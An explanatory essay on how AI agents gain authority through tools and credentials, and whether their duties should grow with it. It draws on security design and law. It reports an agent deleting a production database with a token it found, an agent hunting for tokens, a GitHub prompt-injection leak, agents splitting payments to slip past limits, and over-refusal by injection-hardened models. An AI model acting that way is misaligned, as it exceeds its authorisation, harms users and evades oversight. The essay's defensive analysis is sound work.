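# Should an AI agent's obligations grow with its permissions and tools?

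## How an AI agent comes to hold authority, and how it changes mid-task

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools. It might search files, run commands, send messages or change records in a database. A person or a piece of software must first give it access to the systems it uses, and that access seldom stays fixed. During a single task an agent may gain a password, a new set of tools or a helper, and lose them again an hour later. How an agent gets its access partly determines whether the rules it works under should tighten as that access grows, and which rules should.

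### From text to action

A language model only produces text, and an ordinary program around it, called a harness, turns that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools with descriptions, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask for permission, and the user's request. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model replies with a message, by which point it may have made hundreds of tool calls. The sequence isn't written in advance, because the model chooses each step based on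 what the last one returned.

Many tools connect to systems outside the user's own computer. In 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to such systems. In MCP, a program called a tool server offers tools to the agent. To act on an outside service, the server presents a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder use certain permissions. A permission is one allowed operation on one resource, such as writing to a particular code repository. The outside service checks the credential and carries out the request, but it doesn't receive the conversation that led to the request.

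In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out that a single action can involve four separate parties: the user who asked for it, the model that chose it, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request. Protections may also cover only some of an agent's tools. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks the tool can access, but the sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers. Bolin writes that those tools have to enforce their own limits.

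### Capability, authority and authorisation

Capability is what a model can do given suitable tools. Authority is everything an agent can cause to happen at a given moment, through any tool or credential within its reach. Authorisation is what the people responsible have agreed it may do. In a well-run deployment the three roughly match, which is why people mix them up.

A capable model without tools can only suggest steps for a person to carry out. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the user of such a model opening the calendar, running the pipeline and sending the email one by one. The model may know how to release a piece of software, but its instructions have no effect until a person acts on them.

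If a company gives an administrator's key to a small, cheap model that often confuses similar names, the model could delete the wrong database even if it can't plan anything complex, because the service checks the key, not the skill of whoever holds it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) similarly defines an agent's effective authority as every operation the agent could bring about at a given time, along with the resource each one acts on, including whatever it can reach through credentials and tool servers. The definition does not include the model's ability. Stronger models can confuse names too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest name, which could have belonged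 to someone else.

The last mismatch occurs when an agent has a working credential that nobody meant it to have. In April 2026 a coding agent was working in the test environment of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, when it ran into a credential mismatch. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the agent did not stop to ask but decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched the code and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task. The token worked, and the agent deleted the production database in nine seconds. The company had created that token only to add and remove web domains, as heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reports, and did not know that it also carried authority over everything else in the account. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and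 Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a strong model for its time, so lack of capability was not the problem.

Authorisation is the hardest of the three to pin down, because it often exists only in a sentence the user typed. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) observe that an agent has no such developer or list. In their example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a site for managing code. That request justifies opening the issue and writing in its comment box, but nothing else in the user's account. When the user then adds, "summarize issue 745 for me", the agent's authorisation changes, but its browser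 session still allows the same actions as before.

### A coding assistant connected to GitHub

The example throughout is GitHub, a site where programmers keep code in public and private repositories. Users open issues to report bugs or make requests, and propose code changes through pull requests. GitHub also runs an MCP server, which lets an AI agent do all this on a user's behalf.

Suppose the user connects a coding assistant with a "classic" personal access token, the older and broader kind, and gives the token the repo scope, a bundle of permissions. Parkinson and colleagues count about 40 tools that the assistant can then use in every repository the user can reach, and 16 of those tools can write. If the user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools on that repository.

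The user could have given the agent less access. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* recommends "fine-grained" tokens, which the user can limit to specific repositories and permissions. But a fine-grained token cannot cover several organisations at once, or contribute to public repositories where the user is not a member, so a user who needs to do either has a practical reason to choose a broad token. The user may also want the agent to fix a failing build after the summary, which means writing code, and then to work in a different repository. The security principle of least privilege, that a program should hold only the permissions its job needs, clearly determines what access the agent should have for each task, but that access changes from one task to the next.

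Another option is to shorten the list of tools. For an agent that only reads files and pull requests, loading the two relevant toolsets would switch on 27 tools, so GitHub's server now lets users name the individual tools they want (GitHub, 2025). Since January 2026, the server has also hidden any tool that a classic token lacks the scope to use (GitHub, 2026). Both measures change which tools the model sees, but not what the token permits. If the token is in a settings file and the assistant can also run commands on the user's machine, the assistant may be able to read the token and call GitHub directly. That access is part of the assistant's authority even if nobody planned for it.

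A further weakness of this set-up is that strangers can write text that the assistant will read. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in such text to make an agent act for someone else. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated it on this set-up. The researchers planted a malicious issue in a public repository, then, acting as the user, asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted text, fetched data from the user's private repositories and put it in a pull request on the public one, where anyone could see it. The leaked data included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. The agent's software asked for confirmation of each tool call by default, but many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The attack did not exploit a bug in GitHub's server.

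A blanket rule against following instructions found in files and web pages would be a poor defence against prompt injection, because agents need some outside instructions, such as tool descriptions. Christodorescu and colleagues also describe an agent that opens an issue, finds that it depends on another one, and summarises both. The text it read changed what it did, and the user benefited. This differs from an attack in where the text came from and how far it changed the task, and current agents have trouble establishing where text came from. Injection doesn't change an agent's capability or authority, but it lets a stranger use both. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat it as a way around authorisation as well as a flaw in the model.

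### How authority changes during a task

The simplest way an agent gains authority mid-task is for the user to approve an action it proposes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was built to ask before running commands or modifying files. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, a rate high enough to suggest that they may not read all of them. The company has since put a classifier, a second model that judges proposed actions, in the user's place, so an action can go ahead without a person having looked at it. This is now the default setting on several subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

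An agent's client software can also start a request for more authority. When the client tries something that its token does not cover, the server can refuse and name the scopes required. The client then applies for a new token. Under the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, it should request the new scopes together with all those it had requested before, so that it does not lose permissions it needs for other operations. According to *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026), the reason is that agents' tasks run for a long time, across several systems, and may need additional privileges as new information turns up. This is reasonable, but it lets permissions accumulate. An assistant that starts by reading issues and later pushes a fix will still hold the write scope when it goes back to reading, because the procedure has no step for giving up a scope.

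Connecting a new tool server gives the agent whatever access that server's credentials allow. Bolin notes that a server already in use can also change its list of tools in the middle of a conversation. Adopting such a change takes a lot of extra computation, because the harness can no longer reuse what was already computed.

Credentials that an agent finds for itself are an awkward case. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. Taken strictly, the definition implies that such an agent already has a token's authority if it can read the file containing it, even though we would naturally say it gains that authority when it finds the token. The search only reveals authority that the owner had not accounted for. On this reading, PocketOS's agent could have deleted the database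 before it looked for a token.

An agent can also start sub-agents to take on parts of its work. Sub-agents that share its credentials add workers but no new permissions. But Surapani and colleagues warn that sub-agents may have independent credentials and separate memories, which could let their authority drift. Anthropic explains that a sub-agent receives the main agent's instruction where the user's message would normally be, so whatever the main agent asks for looks fully authorised. Its classifier therefore checks the hand-off before the sub-agent starts and reviews the sub-agent's actions when the results come back. On GitHub, an agent can delegate work with an ordinary tool. GitHub (2026) lists one for its server that assigns an issue to Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, and the repo scope is enough to use it.

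More computing power is harder to classify. The right to run jobs on a cluster of machines is a new permission like any other. But if an agent gets a larger computing allowance for its own running, so that it can think longer or try more often, its permissions stay the same. It can then do far more of what those permissions allow before anyone intervenes, and it may succeed at tasks it would otherwise have failed, so a count of its permissions would not reflect the change.

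Finally, authority can expire. A lease is a grant that ends automatically after a set time. GitHub already offers something close to this. Software registered as a GitHub App can obtain tokens that last one hour and cover only named repositories and permissions, as Parkinson and colleagues note. Under the Model Context Protocol, servers must refuse expired tokens. Expiry does not undo what the agent did or remove what it read, so an assistant that has lost access to a private repository may still have the code in its prompt.

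### What should change with it

Two kinds of rule could respond to these changes. A duty is a rule about how an agent or its operator must act, whether or not anything enforces it. An enforced constraint is a limit that software outside the model imposes, whatever the model decides. Suppose the GitHub assistant has just gained write access to fix a build. A duty might require it to show the user the change before pushing it. A constraint might restrict the new token to that one repository and make it expire after twenty minutes. The assistant can break the duty but not the constraint, although the token's limits do not show whether the user wanted this particular change.

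When an agent's authority changes during a task, should its own duties change, or the enforced constraints around it, or both? The question also arises when an agent loses access, since a rule that tightens when access is gained might loosen when it is lost. The answer depends partly on whether authorisation changed too. A user who approves a write to one repository grants both authority and authorisation, whereas an agent that finds a forgotten token in a file gains only authority.

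An agent can meet duties that vary with its authority only if it knows what authority it has, and sometimes it does. Bolin writes that when a user changes Codex's sandbox or approval settings mid-conversation, the harness adds a message that sets out the new permissions. But that message covers only the harness's own settings, not how far a GitHub token reaches. Parkinson and colleagues find that agent tools rarely show the model what authority it already has, or how much more authority one action would need than another.

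## Should an agent's duties grow with its access? The arguments

The usual case for stricter rules on agents with more access rests on expected harm, which is the chance that something goes wrong multiplied by the damage if it does. The argument has five steps:

1. The expected harm of a task is the chance of an error times the harm within the agent's reach.
2. More authority puts more harm within reach.
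3. The chance of an error does not fall enough to offset this.
4. Extra precaution prevents more harm than it costs.
5. So precaution should rise with authority.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent makes an error in 1 task per 1,000, and a $5 check catches 90% of errors before they do damage. If the worst possible loss is $100, the expected loss is 10 cents a task, and the check saves only 9 cents of that. If the agent has enough access to cause a $1 million loss, the expected loss is $1,000 a task and the same check saves $900, even though the agent's error rate hasn't changed. A check is worth having when the error rate, times the share of errors it catches, times the loss, exceeds the cost of the check. In this example, that happens once the possible loss passes about $5,600.

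American negligence law contains a famous version of this reasoning. *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker's propeller and sank. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours without an excuse. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away, the gravity of the resulting injury and the burden of adequate precautions. The owner would be liable if the burden was less than the probability times the injury. Hand added that the danger varied with place and time, increasing in a storm or a crowded harbour. He held that this owner should have had an attendant aboard during working hours of daylight, because other boats were constantly moving barges in and out.

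### Testing the premises

The example assumes that every error causes the maximum loss, but most don't. An agent with an administrator's key will more often misformat a file than wipe a server. If only 1 error in 1,000 causes the full $1 million loss and the rest cost nothing, the check saves 90 cents and is no longer worth $5. The check's value therefore depends on the average loss per error, while the agent's authority sets only the maximum. The argument still works if the average tends to rise with the maximum, which it probably does, though not in proportion. At PocketOS, the same bad decision would have ended in an error message if the token had covered only web domains, as the company believed it did.

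The link between authority and harm is easier to defend. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that the same text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. But some permissions add more potential harm than others. Read access to a public repository adds almost none, and the power to restore a backup reduces the harm from accidents. Other permissions are dangerous only in combination. Parkinson and colleagues discuss the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with only two of these can't be tricked into leaking secrets in the way Invariant Labs demonstrated on GitHub, so adding the third brings most of the risk.

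Better performance could cancel out the extra harm, but the error rate would have to fall enormously. If the possible loss rises from $100 to $1 million, the error rate must fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million to keep expected harm level. At $1 million, the $5 check is worth its cost unless the error rate falls below about 1 in 180,000. More access can reduce errors, since an agent that can read the logs has less need to guess, but it also makes the agent a more valuable target for prompt injection, which raises the error rate. Only experiments can settle how error rates actually change with access.

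The premise about precaution is the weakest because it depends on how well the check works. Once users stop reading permission prompts like Claude Code's, the prompts may catch very few bad actions. A check that catches 1% of errors and still costs $5 is worth having only when the possible loss exceeds $500,000.

Even if all the premises hold, they support precaution by somebody, not necessarily a stricter duty on the agent. With $1 million at stake, the check still leaves an expected loss of $100 a task. If the operator instead swaps the credential for one that limits the loss to $1,000, the expected loss falls to $1 a task without the check.

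### Rival views

One rival view is that no duty needs to grow, because an agent with any level of access must follow the same rule, which is to stay within what the user authorised and intended. Human agents already work under such a rule. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, an agent must act only within its "actual authority", which covers whatever it reasonably believes its principal, the person it acts for, wishes it to do. Authority in this sense is closer to authorisation than to what an agent is able to do. The rule is the same for a clerk and a finance director. It forbids the GitHub assistant from pushing code while summarising issues, whether its token is broad or narrow, although a broad token gives the assistant more ways to break the rule.

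The rule also works for vague instructions, because actual authority includes implied authority to do what the task needs. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials, gives the example of someone asking an agent to repair a car's brakes. The agent can turn a socket wrench without separate permission but certainly can't open a laboratory for new braking technology, and ordering parts falls somewhere between the two.

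But an agent can stay within its authorisation and still be careless. If a user asks it to delete an old database, it may delete the right one without checking whether anyone has a backup. A defender of the single rule can add a requirement of reasonable care and argue that this doesn't vary either. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Stewart v. Motts* (1995) best supports this argument. Jonathon Stewart was severely burned while helping at a repair shop, when a car backfired after he had poured gasoline into its carburettor. He wanted the trial judge to tell the jury that gasoline called for a "high degree of care". The court held that there is only one standard, reasonable care, and that the care it requires is proportionate to the danger, so someone with a loaded gun must take extraordinary care to meet it.

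Put this way, the single rule and the expected-harm argument recommend nearly the same conduct and differ mostly on whether to say that the duty has grown. The difference still matters in practice, because a jury decides afterwards what was reasonable, with evidence and time to think, while an agent has to decide in the middle of a task whether to stop. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania conceded that a more explicit instruction might have made the issue clearer to the jury, and written tiers of precaution could do the same for an agent.

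Another view bases an agent's duties on each action it takes, regardless of the permissions it holds. In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) define an action as over-privileged when it exercises any authority the user did not grant. This test does not depend on the agent's unused permissions. An agent with an administrator's key that reads one file has done exactly what a read-only agent would have done, so on this view it should not face stricter rules. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) similarly proposes that software check every effect against a grant that describes the task. Its first principle includes the warning that "alignment is not a substitute for authorization", so even a well-meaning agent needs a grant before it acts.

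This view is right about most of what an agent does, but unused power can cause harm too. *Stewart v. Motts* discusses an earlier case, *Kuhns v. Brugger*, in which a grandfather left a loaded handgun in an unlocked dresser drawer and his grandchild accidentally shot another child. He wasn't using the gun, but possessing it obliged him to take care. An unused token in a settings file is a similar hazard, because an injected instruction or a confused sub-agent can trigger its use. Parkinson and colleagues accordingly want planning software to apply an ongoing "holding cost" to authority that an agent keeps but doesn't use. A defender could reply that leaving a gun in a drawer is itself an action. That's fair, but judging that action still requires looking at what the person holds.

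The last alternative is to limit access so that duties never need to grow. This is appealing because it doesn't rely on the agent at all. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can't misuse a credential the operator never supplied, however capable or evasive it is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that permissions follow the current task and change as it develops, with any increase explicitly authorised. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) goes further and makes agents earn access through good conduct, instead of giving them more duties as their access grows. It says the system should immediately cancel an agent's tokens, and those of the agents it delegated to, if the agent's reputation score suddenly drops.

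Limiting access, where possible, is better than adding duties, as the swap to a $1,000 credential showed. But some jobs are dangerous however tightly the operator scopes them. An agent that has to delete a production database, for example, needs a credential that allows the deletion. Limiting access therefore reduces the number of tasks that call for stricter duties but doesn't eliminate the hardest ones.

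### Objections to growing duties

One objection is that caution can block a lot of useful work. Li and Zhao cite an earlier study in which models trained to resist prompt injection failed at the first step on 47–77% of harmless multi-step tasks, compared with 3% for the base model. The models had not yet seen any outside text, so there was no injection to resist. Because that training made the models suspicious in general, the figures don't measure how much work would be lost under a duty that rises only with access. They do show that the $5 price of a check can leave out most of its real cost. If the check in the invented example also blocks 2% of good tasks, each worth $200, it costs about $9, and the loss at which it pays for itself rises from $5,600 to $10,000.

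The reply is that expected harm limits how much precaution is required, as well as requiring some. Hand made this point in 1947 when he wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", since the man had to go ashore at times. By the same argument, an operator should drop a check when its burden exceeds the harm it is expected to prevent. Commercial products don't yet let users adjust checks this finely. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which surveys 21 papers and systems and examines five commercial agents, finds that the commercial agents tend to make users choose between constant permission requests and AI guardrails, which users can't always control.

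Agents can also get around fixed thresholds. If an agent must ask before paying out more than $10,000, it can send $40,000 as five payments of $8,000. This may not be deliberate evasion, since an agent whose payments keep being blocked may settle on whatever amounts go through. A limit on the running total would address this. *Access Control for Agentic AI* recommends that sub-agents draw on a shared allowance, because if each had a separate limit, the total allowed would grow with the number of agents. Limits on an agent's own permissions are harder to protect, since it may be able to act through others. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes an agent that cannot read sensitive data but can approve another's access to it. A person can also raise the limit, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that highly capable systems might manipulate poorly informed users into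 granting more permissions. A running total doesn't prevent that, so the decision to raise a limit needs its own safeguard.

A further objection is that an agent may misjudge its own authority and so apply the wrong tier of duties. Li and Zhao argue that training can't teach a model to respect the grant *A*, because the grant doesn't appear in the text the model reads, and that software outside the model therefore has to do the checking. Their opening example suggests that this claim is too strong. In it, a retrieved document asks an agent to demonstrate an account-deletion feature by removing a particular user. A model trained to resist injection carried out the deletion in 78% of such attacks, but the undefended base model refused, so some of the relevant information must have been in the text. A harness can also state the grant in the prompt, as Codex does for its own sandbox.

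The objection is still right that an agent's self-assessment shouldn't be the only safeguard. External checks can enforce limits that someone has written down, and the agent can have a duty to ask when it is unsure. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests training agents to be uncertain about their principal's goals, because such agents are more likely to seek clarification. This doesn't help when an agent is confidently wrong, which is a good reason to have external checks as well as a duty to ask.

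### Trustees and agents in law

People have given others power over their affairs for centuries, and the law governing these arrangements is the closest existing model for AI agents. Trustees, company directors and lawyers are fiduciaries, who must act loyally for someone else's benefit. Miller (2011) argues in *A Theory of Fiduciary Liability* that this duty follows from discretionary power over another person's practical interests. He builds on *Galambos v. Perez*, a 2009 Supreme Court of Canada decision. Perez, a bookkeeper, had voluntarily advanced about $200,000 to the law firm that employed her, mostly without telling its principal, Galambos. When the firm went bankrupt, she sued him for breach of fiduciary duty. She lost because Galambos held no discretionary power over her interests.

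Miller also asks whether the relevant power is access to someone's interests, influence over them, or legal authority. He settles on legal authority, partly because people can gain access and influence by luck, whereas fiduciary relationships begin on purpose. For example, a stranger who finds your house keys has access to your home but doesn't become your trustee. Fiduciary duties have the same duration and scope as the relationship.

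This supports growing duties less than one might expect. More power brings more of a person's affairs under the duty of loyalty but doesn't make that duty stricter. The duty of care does vary, and in English trust law greater knowledge raises it. *Part I The Duty of Care*, the opening of the Trustee Act 2000, requires care and skill that are "reasonable in the circumstances", with particular regard to a trustee's special knowledge and to the knowledge one can expect of a professional. The section doesn't mention the size of the fund, although "circumstances" could include it. Knowledge is closer to capability than to authority, so by analogy a more capable model might owe more care than a weaker one with the same access.

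Trust law also has rules that support both sides of the dispute over unused power. The schedule to the *Trustee Act 2000* applies the duty of care to a trustee "when exercising" listed powers, such as investing or buying land, which fits the view that duties attach to actions. But the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 809. Control and protection of trust property* requires a trustee to take reasonable steps to take control of the property and protect it, so a trustee who never touches the fund could break that rule.

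The comparison with human fiduciaries fails in several ways. Legal duties have force because those who break them can be made to pay. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a human agent who spends $150 on shipping and may have to cover $50 personally if that part exceeded the agent's authority. An AI agent has no money to pay with. Legal agency also requires the agent's consent, and it isn't clear what would count as consent from a language model.

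Law also relies on duties partly because close control of people's access is impractical. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* notes that companies settled for giving staff permissions by role, because nobody could issue new ones for every task. An AI agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and work out a new set of permissions each time. If that works well, an AI agent should have fewer trust-based duties and more enforced constraints than a human employee with the same job.

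Agency law suggests that the remaining duties fall on the people behind the agent. Dalley explains in *A Theory of Agency Law* that the law lets principals act through agents but doesn't let them escape the consequences of that choice. Similarly, in *Carroll Towing*, the court reduced the barge owner's compensation because the bargee had gone ashore. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) stresses that agency law also covers third parties who deal with the agent, and an agent with wide access can affect many of them. So when an operator gives an AI agent more authority, the most obvious duty to increase is the operator's own duty of care.

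### Hard cases

Nobody had agreed that the PocketOS agent could use the forgotten token it found, so the single rule and the per-action test both forbid using it. Actual authority depends on what an agent reasonably believes its principal wishes, and a key in an unrelated file is poor evidence of those wishes, even if the agent thought the company wanted the problem fixed. On Miller's account, finding the token by chance creates no fiduciary duty towards the hosting account either. The other views miss that the token remains a danger even if this agent leaves it alone, and that telling the owner takes almost no effort. Expected harm accounts for both, so finding a credential should bring a new duty to report it, on top of the existing duty not to use it.

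An administrator's token for a read-only job is a different problem, because here the user did hand over the power. Such excess access is common. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed. Computer-crime law offers little guidance on what an agent with this access owes its user. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), as SCOTUSblog reports, the US Supreme Court voted 6–3 to overturn the conviction of a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database for private purposes. He was entitled to use the database, so his motive didn't matter. Davis Wright Tremaine's *SCOTUS Limits Reach of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2021) describes the majority's test as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either has permission to enter a part of a system or doesn't. An administrator's token gives an agent permission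 to enter nearly every part.

Agency law has a stricter test, under which the job limits what the agent may do. An agent that edits files during a read-only job has exceeded its actual authority, even if its token allowed the edits. The broader token also calls for more care from everyone, because an innocent misreading of the job could damage the whole account. The user should replace the token with a read-only one. Until then, the agent should confirm before any write, which it would rarely need to do with a read-only token because its writes would fail.

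Suppose an agent gets ten times the computing power and no new permissions. Its authorisation is the same, and so is the harm that any one action can do, so both the single rule and the per-action test imply that nothing should change. But if the agent used to complete 200 tasks a day and now completes 2,000, with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, an operator who reviews the logs after five days will find ten errors instead of one. The $5 check on any single task is no more worthwhile than before, but the operator should review the logs more often or cap how much the agent can do between reviews. The expected-harm argument handles this case only if we measure harm per day as well as per task.

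An agent can also lose access to data that is still in its prompt. If its duties depended only on its current permissions, they would relax at this point, and the law suggests that they shouldn't. KPMG had given litigation support to Prince Jefri Bolkiah, and later took on an investigation for a client whose interests conflicted with his. The Independent's *Tuesday Law Report* (1999) records that the House of Lords sided with the prince, holding that a court would stop such work unless it was satisfied that there was no risk of disclosing his confidential information. Expert Evidence's *Prince Jafri v KPMG* explains that the fiduciary relationship ends with the engagement, but the duty of confidentiality continues. According to Mondaq's *the great wall of china or the walls of jericho*, that duty is unqualified, so taking reasonable steps to keep the secret is not enough.

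An AI agent's duties about acting on a system can lapse when its access ends, but its duties about information should last as long as it retains the information. *Access Control for Agentic AI* suggests enforcing this with labels that stay attached to data when it is summarized or passed to other agents. Other parties may need to know that access has ended. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent whose actual authority has ended can keep "apparent authority" for as long as outsiders reasonably believe the actual authority continues. A sub-agent that keeps following orders from an agent whose access has expired is in much the same position as those outsiders.

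The last case is an agent whose access would let it prevent a harm that nobody asked it about. Suppose the GitHub assistant is summarising issues and notices a live payment key in a public file. It has write access and could remove the file, which raises the question of whether the power to help creates a duty to help. *Carroll Towing* offers a partial model, in which the bargee's job was to look and to call for help. Hand found that a bargee on board would have examined the damage and called for help, and that two nearby tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat. The model is only partial because the bargee was also there to take care of the barge, whereas the assistant was there to summarise issues.

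More authority increases both the good an agent can do and the damage it can cause by intervening mistakenly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the assistant is right about such problems 95% of the time, that removing the file prevents a $10,000 loss, and that removing it wrongly breaks a payment system and costs $300,000. Acting alone then saves $9,500 on average but costs $15,000, a net loss of $5,500. Telling the user gets most of the benefit with almost none of the risk. The PocketOS agent was also trying to fix a problem when it deleted the database. So greater access should strengthen the duty to report problems, because the agent sees more, but it shouldn't by itself create a duty to intervene.

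Emergencies are the hardest exception to rule out. If the user is unreachable, the harm is minutes away and the step is easy to reverse, such as pausing a job, the agent may reasonably believe that its user would want it to act. Under the American Law Institute's definition, that belief could bring the step within the agent's authorisation, provided it rests on something the user has communicated. It's safer for the deployer to decide in advance which steps qualify. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) similarly argues that if deployers release a system that acts on its own initiative and make nobody answerable for it, that should be an explicit decision, "not a drift".

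## Least privilege: granting no more than the task needs

Reducing an agent's dangerous access reduces what its duties need to cover. The classic statement of this idea is in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). One of its eight design principles for secure computers is least privilege, under which every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They recommended it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also makes misuse easier to investigate, because fewer programs could have been responsible.

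Two of their other principles matter when an agent's access changes. "Fail-safe defaults" means starting from no access and listing what is allowed. A mistake in that list blocks something legitimate and somebody soon notices, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed. "Complete mediation" means checking every access and being suspicious of systems that reuse old checks, because the permissions may have changed since. Choosing "Always Allow" for an agent's tool makes the software reuse an old check.

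### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, could write debugging output to any file the user named. The company also wanted it to collect usage statistics, so it was allowed to write to any file in the compiler's own folder, which also contained the billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

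A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Hardy's compiler had some authority from the user and some from the company, and it had no way to specify which it was using for a particular write. Hardy points out that the code for debugging output was correct when written and became wrong only when the company gave the compiler extra permission. To foresee the problem, someone would have had to re-examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Similarly, an agent that posts to whichever repository a document mentions does no harm while it can post to only one, but the same behavior can become harmful if the agent gains a credential for another repository mid-task.

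Least privilege would have solved only part of this problem. If the compiler had been able to write only to the statistics file in that folder, the bills would have been safe, but a user could still have overwritten the statistics file by naming it. Hardy's solution was to give the program an unforgeable ticket for each file, which identifies the file and permits writing to it. The compiler would use the user's ticket for debugging output and its own for statistics, so it couldn't mix them up. (Security engineers call such a ticket a "capability", which is unrelated to the capabilities of an AI model.) Surapani and colleagues see prompt injection as a variant of the same problem, since an agent can use the user's authority to follow instructions in text from an untrusted source.

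### From roles to tasks

Most organisations apply least privilege by role. In an example from Saltzer and Schroeder, an airline's reservation agents can make and cancel bookings, while its boarding agents can also print the passenger lists for their flights. A reservation agent has the same permissions for every call. The airline could issue separate permissions for each one, but someone would have to read each request, decide which permissions it needed, and revoke them afterwards.

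For an AI agent, software can do this from the written task in under a second. "Summarise the open issues in this repository" names an action and a resource, which make up most of a permission. But many companies set up agents as they do employees, with one fixed set of credentials for everything the role might require.

### How far practice falls short

*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) reports that 99.8% of the GitHub workflows it studied were over-privileged, meaning that they kept the default read and write access. A workflow is a script that GitHub runs automatically, for example to test each code change. Of the 447,238 workflows collected, using data up to July 2021, only about 900 contained a setting that changed the default.

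The figure therefore measures how rarely developers changed a setting, not quite how many workflows had access they didn't need. The researchers found repositories by looking for activity from GitHub's automation account, so some of the workflows probably needed write access. Developers who did change the setting weren't always strict, as only 62% of the 900 workflows were read-only.

In February 2023, GitHub announced a read-only default for new organisations, while existing ones kept their settings (GitHub, 2023). *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) examined 12,915 jobs, the units that make up workflows, from the most-starred repositories and found that 46.3% were over-privileged. This suggests that over-privilege remains common even in popular projects, but it doesn't show that the problem has halved, because both the sample and the test were different.

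The best-known figure for cloud computing comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which found that identities (accounts for people or software) used just 1% of the permissions they held. The figure draws on more than 500 risk assessments, but Microsoft doesn't explain how it calculated the average or over what period. More than 60% of the identities had used no permissions in the previous 90 days, so forgotten accounts may explain much of the gap. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* puts the share at 2%, based on 209 million identities.

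Microsoft was selling a product to fix this problem, and an unused permission may still be necessary. A company may go years without restoring a backup and still need permission to do it. But even if the true share were ten times higher, most of the access would be idle. An agent that runs on one of these accounts gets all of that access.

### Five places to narrow an agent's privilege

An operator can restrict the tools an agent sees, the calls it makes, the arguments of those calls, the data that comes back, and the work it passes to sub-agents. Most agents need several of these restrictions, because each misses something that another can catch.

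Hiding a tool stops the model from choosing it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes a filter that hides risky tools until the task requires them and a trusted step has recorded the authorisation. For example, an agent replying to an email can't see the "send" tool until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient, and an agent that only has to summarise the email never sees it. Iyer and Babu tested seven models on 80 tasks, with three versions of an injected instruction for each task. The models made the dangerous call in 25% of trials with a simpler filter that showed whichever tool came next in the task, regardless of risk, and in none with the risk-aware filter.

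All seven models scored 25% because the simpler filter showed the dangerous tool in a quarter of the trials, and every model then called it. The experiment is therefore more informative about the filters than about the models. It also assumes that an agent can act only through its visible tools, which isn't true of a coding assistant that can read its own token.

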